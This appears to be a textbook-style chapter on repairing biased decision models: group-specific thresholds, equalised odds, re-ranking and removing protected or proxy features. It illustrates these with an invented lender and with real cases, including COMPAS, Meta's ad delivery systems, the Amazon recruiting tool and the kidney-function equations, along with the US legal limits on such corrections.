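The lender in the example needs both of its output labels, so it cannot repair its model by deleting one, but it can change which applicants receive which label. In this method, called relabelling of outputs, the lender keeps the score that f computes for each applicant but changes how it turns that score into a decision. The training labels in its records stay the same. In most versions, the last step, g, uses the applicant's group as well as the score, and this causes most of the legal problems.

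### A separate threshold for each group

The lender's single threshold of 0.55 falls between A's score of 0.60 and B's score of 0.40. The lender could instead set a separate threshold for each group.

| Threshold for A | Threshold for B | Approved in A | Approved in B | Approved applicants who would truly repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 800 | 0 | 480 |
| 0.55 | 0.40 | 800 | 200 | 600 |
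| 0.61 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering B's threshold to 0.40 approves everyone, just as deleting "refused" would, and so ends the allocative harm. But the lender may never find out that B's loans perform as well as A's. If its records keep listing a third of B's good payers as defaulters, they will show 80 repayments out of 200. The correction will then look like an expensive favour to B, and a manager who trusted those figures would soon restore the old threshold.

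Correcting the decision also leaves the score wrong, along with anything else the lender computes from it, such as the interest rate. Suppose the lender recovers three-quarters of the money when a borrower defaults and sets interest to break even. For a repayment probability p, the rate is 0.25(1 − p)/p, which is 16.7% at A's score of 0.60 and 37.5% at B's score of 0.40. On a loan of $1,000, a borrower in B pays about $208 more than an equally reliable borrower in A.

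The last row of the table also closes the gap between the groups. With A's threshold above 0.60, the lender approves nobody in either group. This is called levelling down, which means making outcomes equal by worsening those of the better-treated group without benefiting the other. Redistribution is different because somebody gains. If the lender had money for only 800 loans, for example, each loan to someone in B would mean one fewer in A. A measure of the gap alone does not distinguish the second row from the third.

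### Equalised odds

Separate thresholds need a target. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed the best-known one in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). Write d = 1 for an approval and y = 1 for an applicant who would repay. Equalised odds requires

P(d = 1 | y, group A) = P(d = 1 | y, group B), for y = 1 and for y = 0.

Good payers then have the same chance of approval in both groups, and so do bad payers. A weaker version, equality of opportunity, requires this only for good payers.

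The method works on a finished model. For each group it picks two probabilities: p₁, the chance that an approval stands, and p₀, the chance that a refusal becomes an approval. If the model approves a share T of a group's good payers and a share F of its bad payers, the new shares are

T′ = p₁T + p₀(1 − T)

F′ = p₁F + p₀(1 − F).

The owner looks for the four probabilities, two per group, that make T′ and F′ the same in both groups with the lowest expected loss. This is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that a computer solves quickly.

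Suppose a model approves 80% of good payers and 40% of bad payers in one group, but 60% and 30% in another. Setting p₁ to 0.75 and p₀ to 0 in the first group, and leaving the second alone, gives approval rates of 60% and 30% in both. The lender does this by refusing a random quarter of the people the model approved in the first group. For every 100 good payers in that group, 20 lose their loans, and nobody in the second group gains one. If defaults cost the lender little, the method would instead approve extra applicants at random.

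An owner with access to the model's scores needs less randomness. It can give a group a single threshold or mix two, such as by approving everyone above 0.70 and a random half of those between 0.60 and 0.70. With two thresholds, people with identical files may still get different answers. This is hard to explain to the person who is refused, and American lenders have to give applicants the reasons for a refusal.

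Hardt, Price and Srebro tried their method on about 300,000 American credit scores from 2003. A lender that ignored race would earn 99.3% of the profit it could make by setting the most profitable threshold for each race. It would earn 92.8% under equality of opportunity, 80.2% under equalised odds, and 69.8% if it approved the same share of every race, whatever their repayment rates. These figures assume that the recorded defaults are correct.

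For the invented lender, everyone in a group has the same score, so the only way to meet equalised odds is to approve the same random share of both groups. In the records, 560 of the 1,000 applicants repaid, or 56%. This is just above the lender's break-even point of 55%, so the method approves everybody. If a small change in the lender's costs raised the break-even point to 57%, the method would approve nobody, and the result would be complete levelling down instead of a full repair.

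### Close calls and rankings

Kamiran, Karim and Zhang (2012) used reject-option classification to confine relabelling to doubtful cases. The model's owner chooses a band around the cut-off. Members of the disadvantaged group within that band get the favourable label, and members of the advantaged group get the unfavourable one. The model's other decisions stand. They reasoned that changing decisions near the cut-off sacrifices little accuracy, because the model is least sure there, and that prejudice is most likely to affect close decisions.

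This method suits a model whose scores are slightly off. In the lending example, A's scores are 0.05 above the cut-off and B's are 0.15 below it. A band of 0.03 on either side of the cut-off changes nothing. A band of 0.10 covers A but not B, so nobody gets a loan. A band of 0.16 covers both, so the lender refuses all of A and approves all of B. No width fixes the failure, because B's scores are badly wrong rather than uncertain.

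When a system returns an ordered list instead of a yes or no, the owner can re-rank it. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019) described how the professional network LinkedIn did this for recruiters' searches. The owner sets a target share for each group, often its share of the qualified candidates. The program then fills the list from the top, taking the highest-scoring candidate left unless a group is about to fall below its target. Suppose half the candidates are women and the model ranks three men ahead of the first woman. The first woman moves from fourth place to second, and the third man drops to fifth if a second woman is needed by fourth place. In LinkedIn's test, nearly three times as many searches gave representative results, with no measurable loss to the business. The candidates' scores stay the same, so a recruiter who sorts by score gets the old order back.

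### When fairness measures conflict

In general, no thresholds satisfy every reasonable measure of fairness at once. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) considered three conditions on a score. The score should be calibrated, so that in each group 60% of the people who score 0.60 repay. People who repay should have the same average score in both groups, and so should those who don't. They proved that all three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same base rate, which here is the share of each group that repays. The conditions can hold approximately only when one of those two exceptions is approximately true.

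Chouldechova (2017) proved a related result for decisions, and a little algebra is enough to see why it holds. Let b be a group's base rate and V the share of approved applicants who repay. Approved good payers make up bT of the group and approved bad payers (1 − b)F, so V = bT / (bT + (1 − b)F). Rearranged, this is

F = (b / (1 − b)) × ((1 − V) / V) × T.

If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate but different base rates, they must have different false positive rates. Suppose a lender approves 80% of the good payers in both groups, and 80% of the people it approves in each group repay. It then approves 30% of the bad payers in a group where 60% of people are good payers, but only about 13% in a group where 40% are.

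A dispute over COMPAS, a score that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, prompted this work. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend had been rated as higher risk, against 23% of white defendants. The score's vendor replied that a higher-risk rating was correct about 60% of the time for both groups. Both sets of figures were right, but the score could not treat the groups equally on both measures because their recorded rates of reoffending differed.

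Whoever chooses a correction therefore has to decide whose complaint counts most. If wrongly refused applicants suffer the worst harm, equal treatment of good payers is a sensible target, but the owner has to accept that an approval will mean different things in different groups. If others rely on the score itself, as when a bank sells its loans to investors, calibration matters more.

The first question is whether the base rates really differ. Here they do not, since both groups' true repayment rate is 60%, and a score of 0.60 for everyone would meet all of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions. The theorems appear to force a choice because 40 false entries in the lender's records put the base rates at 60% and 40%, and the model is perfectly calibrated on those records. Only correcting the records would remove this apparent conflict.

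### Meta's Variance Reduction System

The largest documented correction of this kind concerns advertising on Meta's platforms, including Facebook. An advertiser chooses a target audience, and Meta's delivery algorithm selects which people in that audience see the advertisement. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues found in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) that job and housing advertisements reached audiences skewed by gender and race even when the advertiser's targeting was neutral. Facebook had begun to remove targeting options from such advertisements, but Meta later acknowledged that people's interests and activity could still affect which groups saw them.

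In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act and settled at once. ProPublica called the case the federal government's first challenge to algorithmic bias under that law. According to the department's page on the case, Meta paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty, and stopped using a tool that built audiences for housing ads by algorithm. Meta also agreed to build the Variance Reduction System.

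The system starts from a comparison. The eligible ratio e for a group is its share of all the advertisements, from any advertiser, that Meta showed to the target audience in the past 30 days. The delivery ratio d is the group's share of the impressions of one particular advertisement, an impression being a single showing. The variance is half the sum of the differences over all groups:

variance = ½ Σ |e − d|.

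Variance here means the share of impressions that would have to move from one group to another to match the groups' shares of eligible impressions, which differs from its usual meaning in statistics. Suppose men and women each account for half of the eligible impressions, but a housing advertisement has had 400 impressions among men and 600 among women. The variance is ½(0.1 + 0.1), or 10%, and moving 100 of the 1,000 impressions from women to men would bring it to zero. Meta takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

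To move impressions, the system changes bids. Every time a user could see an advertisement, Meta runs an auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the rule:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score.

The estimated action rate is the model's prediction of how likely the user is to click or take another action the advertiser wants. The Variance Reduction System multiplies the bid without changing that prediction. In an invented example, an ad for a flat with a bid of 2, an action rate of 0.03 and a quality score of 0.01 has a value of 2 × 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.07 and loses to a rival ad at 0.08. Multiplying the bid by 1.25 raises the ad's value to 0.085, so it wins. A separate machine-learning module decides whether to adjust the bid up or down. It receives the latest variance and a numerical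 summary of the user, but no entry for the user's race or gender.

### Targets and compliance reports

Meta had to bring only a set share of advertisements, called coverage, within each variance threshold. In a letter to the court, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set out the coverage targets, which took effect in stages over 2023. The table gives the first and last targets for housing advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions, along with the results for May to August 2024 from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

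| Variance | Target, April 2023 | Target, December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 82.6% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 73.2% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 72.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 54.3% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met the slightly lower targets for all advertisements with at least 300 impressions.

Guidehouse, a consulting firm, was the independent reviewer. Meta proposed and paid it, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse's own calculation of coverage matched Meta's exactly on every measure, but it used totals that Meta had supplied for each advertisement. Guidehouse had no data on individual users, so it tested the calculation on a synthetic population and found that the results were sensitive to the confidence threshold for assigning someone a race. It judged Meta's threshold of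 50% reasonable and standard. The reports are good evidence that Meta calculated coverage correctly from its totals, but weaker evidence that the totals were accurate. Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse received no information on cost.

### The 2025 audit

Imana and colleagues measured the system's effect from outside by buying advertisements. They ran each advertisement twice, once declared as housing, which switches the system on, and once undeclared. Real housing advertisements must carry the declaration, so they used advertisements for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial service. From North Carolina's voter records they built audiences of 30,000 people, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Each advertisement ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20, and the two versions went to separate audiences so that they would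 not bid against each other. The researchers ran three pairs for each combination of the six advertisements and two attributes, 36 pairs in all.

The system reduced variance by race from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 pairs, and to below 5% in 15 of them. There was less variance by gender to reduce, since 15 of the 18 pairs were already below 5% without the system.

These figures look better than they should because of how Imana and colleagues estimated the eligible ratio. Outsiders cannot see that ratio, so the researchers used the average delivery ratio of the advertisements for which the system was on, and those advertisements were bound to lie fairly close to their own average. The result shows that the system pushes different advertisements towards a common audience, but not that Meta chose the right one.

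The figures on reach and cost do not depend on that estimate. With the system on, the same budget reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. The audit also measured each group's reach in six pairs for the hair product advertisement, which would otherwise go mostly to Black women. In four pairs, both groups saw the advertisement less. In a fifth, one group's reach fell substantially with no comparable gain for the other. This is levelling down, although the sample was small and the advertisement was deliberately skewed. Nothing in the settlement prevented it, because the settlement set no minimum for total impressions.

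The settlement's measure has other gaps. It counts impressions rather than people, so an advertisement that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times has no variance by gender. It also gives every advertisement equal weight, however many impressions it receives. Imana and colleagues examined almost 33,000 political advertisements, for which Meta publishes figures, and found that the largest 19% accounted for 79% of the impressions. Since the target for race lets 19% of housing advertisements exceed the 10% limit, Meta could in theory meet it while exempting the advertisements that account for most impressions, though the audit has no evidence that it did so.

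Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, a plain-language guide based on the audit, adds that the system covers only race and gender, although the law also protects disability, national origin and other characteristics. A system that balances race and gender separately can miss groups defined by both, such as Black women. Ebadolahi also argues against a goal that depends on past delivery, as the eligible ratio does.

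Imana and colleagues tested whether the loss of reach was avoidable by splitting a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and comparing them with a single $20 campaign under Meta's system. Over another 36 comparisons, the split campaigns nearly always reached more people in every group, at a lower cost per person. Equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions, and Imana and colleagues present the method as proof that something better exists rather than as a finished replacement. Advertisers could seldom split the budget this way themselves, because they don't know their audience's race and Meta's rules forbid them to target housing advertisements by gender. Meta would have to do it for them, using its own estimates of race.

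### After court oversight

Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) announced that the company would extend the system to job and credit advertisements, which the settlement did not require. The audit tested this with the advertisement for the hair product and found a much smaller correction in these categories, where no court had set a target. The audience was 60% to 65% Black without the system, 55% to 60% when the advertisement was declared as employment or credit, and 43% to 44% when it was declared as housing.

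That result matters because the settlement's term was due to end on 27 June 2026. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced an extension or said whether the system still runs. The last compliance report listed on the department's case page is one that Guidehouse revised in December 2024, eighteen months before the term was due to end. Meta's instructions for advertisers as of May 2026, *Special Ad Categories*, still restrict targeting by age, gender and location for housing, jobs and financial products, but do not mention the Variance Reduction System. The most practical way to find out whether the system still runs is now to repeat the paired test, which an outsider could do for a few hundred dollars.

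### Legal limits in the United States

American law distinguishes disparate treatment (treating someone differently because of a protected attribute) from disparate impact (using a neutral rule that harms one group more without sufficient justification). A threshold that depends on the applicant's race uses disparate treatment to try to correct disparate impact.

In the 1980s, US public employment offices reported scores on a common aptitude test as percentiles within each racial group, so the same raw score could give different results. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned this practice. Employers may not adjust scores on employment-related tests, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Few courts have considered whether a hiring model is such a test, but a program that scores candidates fits the description easily.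 If it is one, equalised odds, reject-option relabelling and separate thresholds are all unlawful in hiring when they use these attributes, even if they make the scores more accurate.

The rule in lending is almost as strict. Regulation B, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, forbids creditors to consider race or sex when evaluating creditworthiness. If the groups in the invented lender's model were races, the lender would violate this rule even before correcting anything, because the model takes the group as an input. Lowering group B's threshold would be a second violation, although it would give good payers the loans they deserve.

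Defenders of group-specific adjustment argue that such cases aren't preferences. If a score of 0.40 in B means the same real risk as 0.60 in A, a common threshold holds B to a higher standard, and separate thresholds treat people with the same risk alike. Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that the law does not always forbid using a protected attribute to make a prediction more accurate. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted a similar argument for sex in *State v. Loomis* (2016), allowing COMPAS to consider gender because this improved accuracy. Using race is harder to justify because courts review racial classifications by government much more strictly. A lender would also need to prove that its scores are wrong, and its own records would be evidence against it.

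The timing of a repair also affects its legal risk. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because no Black candidate had scored high enough for immediate promotion. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for thinking that the exam would make it liable. But the Court did not object to considering race while designing a test so that everyone has a fair chance. Kim (2022) draws on this distinction in *Race-Aware Algorithms* to argue that developers may lawfully consider race to remove bias while building a model. On that reading, changing decisions after the scores are in carries the most legal risk of the available repairs.

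Meta's system avoids part of the problem by using estimated race only in aggregate and keeping each individual's race out of the bid. Its purpose is still to change the racial make-up of an audience, which a challenger could call an indirect racial classification. No court ruled on this, because both parties had agreed to the system. Splitting the budget by race would be easier to understand and probably easier to challenge.

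As of late 2026, the bans on disparate treatment still stand, but federal pressure to correct disparate impact has weakened. An April 2025 executive order told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability, and in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing that liability from Regulation B. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026) describes attempts to cut off funds for local enforcement groups, and says that federal agencies refused to share complaint data with the Alliance for the first time since its reports began in 1996. The Alliance is an advocacy organisation that takes a side in this debate, but the refusal leaves outsiders with less evidence for either side.

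Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims because an executive order cannot repeal a statute. In employment, these claims rest on the Civil Rights Act of 1991, and in housing, on the Supreme Court's 2015 reading of the Fair Housing Act. A company whose model disadvantages one group can therefore still be sued if it does nothing, and can also be sued if it corrects the decisions by race.

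## Removing input features

Correcting decisions by race is legally risky, so many organisations instead delete the column for race or sex from the training data and retrain the model. Researchers call this fairness through unawareness, which *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) defines as excluding all protected attributes from the decision-making process. The model must then give the same score to two applicants whose files differ only in race.

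Companies accused of discrimination cite the absence of an input feature in their defence. *The Input Fallacy* (Gillis, 2022) describes a complaint that Goldman Sachs had given a man a credit line twenty times his wife's. The bank replied that its algorithms "do not know your gender".

That reply depends on two premises, neither of which is true in general. The first is that a model cannot use an attribute it does not receive, and the second is that a model cannot discriminate by an attribute it cannot use.

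### How other inputs reveal the attribute

After the owner removes an input, the remaining inputs often still carry the same information. Researchers call this redundant encoding. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the examples of a name on a CV and a combination of inputs such as a browsing history, either of which can reveal a person's gender.

Suppose the remaining features x determine the group exactly, through some rule r(x). Any model F(x, group) then has a twin, F(x, r(x)), which never receives the group but gives the same answers. More often, x reveals the group only in part. The best possible prediction from x alone is then

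P(repay | x) = P(A | x) × P(repay | x, A) + P(B | x) × P(repay | x, B).

The new score is an average of the scores that the two groups would have had, weighted by how likely a person with features x is to belong to each group. The more x reveals about the group, the closer the new score is to the old one. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training favours any pattern that improves the predictions.

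Gillis measured how much ordinary credit data reveal about applicants, using mortgage applications collected by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. One model predicted whether an applicant was older than the local median, and another predicted marital status, each from the other variables in the file. The age model scored 0.84 and the marital status model scored 0.90, where the score is the chance that the model ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1. Shopping or browsing records would probably reveal more.

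These results do not prove that a model that predicts default would use age. Gillis accepts that if an attribute matters only as a sign of something else, such as wealth, a model may use other signs of wealth instead. The risk is greatest when the attribute itself affects repayment, as age may do.

The invented lender now removes the group and retrains its model on neighbourhood alone.

| Neighbourhood | Applicants in A | Applicants in B | Repaid, according to matching past records | Score | Decision |
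|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 640 | 40 | 400 of 680 | 0.588 | Approve |
| South | 160 | 160 | 160 of 320 | 0.50 | Refuse |

The formula gives the same scores. In the North, 94.1% of applicants belong to A, so the score is 0.941 × 0.60 + 0.059 × 0.40, or 0.588.

The lender now approves 80% of A and 20% of B, so the gap falls from 100 points to 60. Half of that reduction is levelling down, because A's approval rate falls by 20 points while B's rises by 20. Because A is larger, 160 people in A lose their loans while only 40 in B gain one. The number of good payers who get a loan falls from 480 to 408, and the lender still refuses 96 of the 120 good payers in B. The false entries about B are still in the records and now lower the score of everyone in the South, so people in A who live there lose their loans because of errors in their neighbours' files.

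### When one rule fits two groups differently

Removing an attribute can produce unequal results even if the other inputs do not reveal it. A model trained without the attribute has to give each input the same weight for everyone, although the input may mean different things in different groups.

Gillis illustrates this with a simulation. Ability is equally common among minority and other applicants and makes people more likely to repay, but the lender sees only whether they went to college. Minority applicants face discrimination in admissions, so fewer of them attend, and a model that isn't given race rates them as riskier. When Gillis adds race to the model, the estimates for the two groups move closer together, because not having gone to college is weaker evidence of low ability in a group that colleges discriminate against.

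In real loans, the error can also go the other way. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited 79,251 personal loans from an American online platform whose model received neither race nor gender. The annual return was 7.7% on loans to Black borrowers, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It was 8.3% for men and 9.1% for women. These returns mean that Black borrowers paid too little for their actual risk and women paid too much.

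The platform withheld its own risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained a model on the same inputs, without race or gender. They had to infer borrowers' race and gender from names and addresses, which adds some error. The model underestimated the default risk of Black borrowers and overestimated that of women. Including both attributes corrected the estimates, but it would also have lowered the approval rate for Black applicants by three percentage points, and fair-lending law forbids using them. Excluding protected attributes can therefore help one protected group and harm another, and a lender cannot tell which without measuring the effect on each.

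### Equal procedure as a separate aim

Defenders of removal can reply that it was meant to make the process fair, not to equalize results. Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that “Don’t See Color”*, call fairness of process procedural and fairness of outcomes distributive, and they class removal as procedural. By that standard, removal helps in the lending example. The original model approved an applicant from group A in the South and refused one from group B in the same street. The new model no longer uses the group directly and gives both applicants the same answer.

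Outsiders can also verify this kind of equality. Gillis points out that a loan officer who meets an applicant cannot avoid noticing the person's race, whereas an auditor can read a model's list of inputs. If the lender's groups are races, Regulation B requires removing race from the inputs anyway, so the practical question for an American lender is whether removal is enough.

The reply becomes weaker the more the other inputs reveal about a person's group. If they determine the group exactly, the procedure is equal only in the sense that group is not listed as a separate input. In the lender's new model, neighbourhood partly reveals the group. It predicts nothing about repayment beyond what the group predicts, so any difference in scores between North and South is a smaller version of the difference between A and B.

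### Facebook's Special Ad Audiences

A lawsuit against Facebook made it possible to test the removal of input features on a large working system. The company's Lookalike Audiences tool took an advertiser's list of people, such as its customers, and found other users who resembled them. In March 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook over discrimination in housing advertisements. Under a settlement in March 2019, Facebook built a second version, Special Ad Audiences, for housing, job and credit advertisements. It worked the same way but did not consider age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, interests or ZIP code.

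Both versions were available at once, so Sapiezynski and colleagues could compare them. From New York's voter records they made seven lists of 10,000 people, with the share of men ranging from none to all. They gave each list to both tools, and each tool returned an audience of about 2.3 million users. They then ran the same advertisement to both audiences between October and December 2019. They used a neutral advertisement for Google's search engine because Facebook would have detected a real housing or job advertisement and refused to run it with the unrestricted tool. Facebook's reports gave the age and gender of the people reached.

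The list of women produced an audience that was 96.1% female with the features and 91.2% female without them. The list of men produced an audience that was over 99% male with the features and over 95% male without them. A list with equal numbers of men and women produced an audience that was only about 30% female, which roughly indicates what the tool would deliver with no signal of gender. Removing the features therefore lowered the female share of the women's list audience by about 5 percentage points, compared with a drop of roughly 66 points if the tool had no signal of gender.

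Age followed the same pattern. Six lists, each from one age bracket, produced audiences of similar age with either tool. Removing the features made the most difference for people aged 65 and over, lowering the average age by up to six years.

Facebook did not report race, so Sapiezynski and colleagues used voter lists instead. They gave the tools lists of 10,000 Black and 10,000 white voters from North Carolina. They then took separate lists of 900,000 voters of each race. To measure what share of each list was in the resulting audience, they excluded that list and checked how far Facebook's estimate of the audience's size fell.

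| Source list | Tool | Share of Black voters included | Share of white voters included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | With the features | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters | Without the features | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | With the features | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters | Without the features | 10.4% | 35.8% |

Removing the features slightly increased the skew for the Black source list, and repeated tests with other random lists confirmed this. The two tools did not differ significantly for white source lists. The features Facebook removed included political views, yet with either tool, an audience based on registered Democrats included Democrats at about 1.6 times the rate of Republicans.

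Sapiezynski and colleagues also considered an employer seeking applicants similar to its current staff, using Facebook as the example. They generated 12 million possible company e-mail addresses, of which 11,000 matched users. When they showed a job advertisement to the resulting Special Ad audience, 88% of the people reached were men, compared with 54% for an audience based on random phone numbers. Facebook reported that its workforce was 63% male.

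The evidence on race is weaker than the evidence on gender, because most of each audience lay outside North Carolina's voter records. The gender and age figures also include the effect of Facebook's delivery algorithm, but that affected both tools alike. The employer test was a single experiment. None of this means that Facebook broke the settlement, and Sapiezynski and colleagues say that they do not believe it did. The company removed the features it had promised to remove, and the audiences hardly changed. (Meta later gave up the tool for housing advertisements and began correcting their delivery instead.)

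In *How Facebook's Advertising Algorithms Can Discriminate By Race and Ethnicity*, Zang repeated the race test in January 2020 and January 2021 with a comparison sample of one million Black and one million white voters. When the source list was made up of Black voters, Black voters made up 83% of the overlap between the Special Ad audience and the sample in 2020, and 76% in 2021. For lists of Black voters with typically Black names and ZIP codes, the figures were 97% and 89%. The skew for Asian source lists had almost disappeared by 2021, so results for one group don't always apply to another.

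### Near-equivalents of removed terms

Facebook also removed some of the categories advertisers could select by hand. In August 2020 it withdrew "African American (US)", a group it had inferred from users' behaviour. Five months later Zang found that advertisers could still choose "African-American Culture". In North Carolina the old option had reached about 150,000 Black and 428,000 white voters, while the remaining one reached about 142,000 Black and 109,000 white voters. The remaining option therefore targeted Black users more precisely than the one Facebook removed.

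In a later round, Facebook removed ad-targeting options related to race, religion, health, politics and sexual orientation. The Markup's *Facebook Promised to Remove “Sensitive” Ads. Here’s What It Left Behind* compared the options before and after. Facebook had removed "BET", a television channel aimed at Black viewers, but left "BET Hip Hop Awards", whose audience overlapped with BET's by 99%. It had also removed "Gay pride" but left "RuPaul's Drag Race", which reached more than 13 million of the same people. Facebook quietly removed several of these terms after The Markup asked about them, and said the process was ongoing. A recruiter for medical studies of gay and bisexual men, who had switched to targeting by the television programme, said the change had only made the work more complicated.

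Amazon had a similar problem with words in job applications. Reuters reported in 2018 that the company had trained an experimental recruiting tool on ten years of CVs, most of them from men. The tool marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a club. Engineers made it neutral to those terms but could not rule out that it would use other signs of gender, and Amazon dropped the project. Gillis blames the mostly male hiring data, while Sapiezynski and colleagues cite the case as an example of redundant encoding. Both explanations can be right, since the past data led the model to score men higher and the remaining words allowed it to identify them.

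### Removing the proxies too

A developer can remove the proxies as well, which *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) calls suppression. If the invented lender drops neighbourhood, its model has no inputs left, so it gives everyone the overall recorded rate of 0.56, just above the threshold. The lender then approves everybody, as it would under equalised odds, and the gap closes.

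The lender loses nothing by dropping neighbourhood, because in this city it is unrelated to who will actually repay. Real inputs usually help predict both a borrower's group and whether they will repay. Gillis removed race and the ten variables most correlated with it from a simulated lender's model. The gap in median predicted risk between white and non-white borrowers shrank but did not close, because many weak signals together can reveal a borrower's race even when no single one does.

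It is also hard to decide what counts as a proxy. Lenders often keep green, yellow and red lists of variables, according to Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*. Sharma, who works for the lender Upstart, proposes a test that looks for the values of a feature that reveal most about group membership. An average measure such as correlation can miss a feature that identifies only a few members of a group, although a complex model could still use it. The test compares two odds:

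strength of evidence = odds of membership at those values / odds of membership overall.

In the South, half the applicants belong to B, so the odds that an applicant belongs to B are 1. Among all applicants, the odds are 200 to 800, or 0.25. The strength of evidence is the first figure divided by the second, which is 4. Sharma lets the lender choose the limit above which a feature is treated as a proxy. Neighbourhood would be a proxy if the limit were 3, but not if it were 10.

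Sharma also suggests adjusting a flagged feature instead of removing it. The length of a credit history helps to predict default but also reveals age, so a lender could cap it at a number of years that many younger borrowers reach. Both the test and the adjustment deal with one feature at a time, so combinations of features can still reveal the group. In practice, lenders' methods of testing for discrimination and searching for fairer models vary widely, according to *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), which is based on 35 interviews with people in the field.

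### Race in kidney-function estimates

The strongest case for removing an input feature comes from medicine. Doctors assess kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of fluid the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring it directly is laborious, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The standard American equation from 2009 used creatinine, age, sex and race. Its developers fitted it to 8,254 people whose GFR they had measured, according to *Estimated glomerular filtration rate in observational and interventional studies*.

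In those data, Black participants had a higher average GFR than others of the same age, sex and creatinine level, so the equation multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for a patient recorded as Black. Greater muscle mass was a common explanation, but the evidence for it was weak, and race is a crude substitute for measuring muscle. The multiplier made Black patients' kidneys look healthier, which could delay a diagnosis, a referral to a specialist or a place on the transplant list.

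In July 2020, two American kidney organisations formed a task force to reconsider the use of race. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* reports that the task force recommended that all US laboratories immediately adopt a 2021 equation refitted without race. Inker and colleagues developed the equation and tested it on people whose GFR was known. The table gives the median error in millilitres per minute, adjusted to a standard body size.

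| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, with the multiplier left out | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Leaving out the multiplier treats every patient as non-Black, which amounts to giving the old model a constant input. The resulting error falls entirely on Black patients, whereas refitting the model spreads it over both groups. The share of estimates within 30% of the measured value rose from about 85% to 87% for Black participants and fell from about 90% to 87% for the others.

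Accuracy is therefore more equal, but the two median errors now have opposite signs, and the difference between them has grown from 3.2 to 7.5. Omitting race worsened the estimates more in a study by Hsu and colleagues. According to *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, they found larger bias and poorer accuracy when they left race out of equations based on creatinine. Both teams considered cystatin C, another substance in the blood, a better solution.

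Small changes in the estimate matter because treatment depends on cut-offs. American patients can start accumulating waiting time for a transplant when their GFR is 20 or less. The next table applies both equations to invented 50-year-old men at two creatinine levels (in milligrams per decilitre).

| Patient | Creatinine | 2009 estimate | 2021 estimate | Effect on waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
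| Black | 3.70 | 20.8 | 19.1 | Becomes eligible |
| Not Black | 3.70 | 18.0 | 19.1 | Stays eligible |
| Black | 3.45 | 22.7 | 20.7 | Stays ineligible |
| Not Black | 3.45 | 19.5 | 20.7 | Loses eligibility |

Black patients thus qualify earlier for transplants and specialist care, and some other patients qualify later. But some Black patients lose access to certain drugs that require healthy kidneys or can no longer donate a kidney, while some other patients gain these options. The new equation does not by itself restore the waiting time Black patients have already lost.

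Removal worked better here than at Facebook partly because it is hard to infer race from the remaining inputs (creatinine, age and sex), whereas Facebook had thousands of signals about each user. It also helped that the harm came from one visible multiplier. The remaining error now tends to make Black patients' care start earlier, which many doctors would consider a fair trade-off after years of delay. Someone who cares most about an accurate estimate for each patient could reasonably disagree.

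### The input fallacy

American lending law has long focused on the inputs to a decision. Disparate-treatment cases depend on whether a protected attribute affected the decision, and even in disparate-impact cases much of the argument is about which policy or input caused the unequal results. Gillis argues that these questions suited lenders that used a few criteria but do not suit models built on correlations among many inputs. The input fallacy is the belief that controlling the inputs will make such a model non-discriminatory.

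Gillis applies the argument to three policies: removing protected attributes, removing proxies, and allowing only inputs approved in advance. An approved list would probably favour traditional data such as credit scores. This could shut out people without a formal credit history, who are disproportionately from racial minorities, even though their rent records might show that they are reliable.

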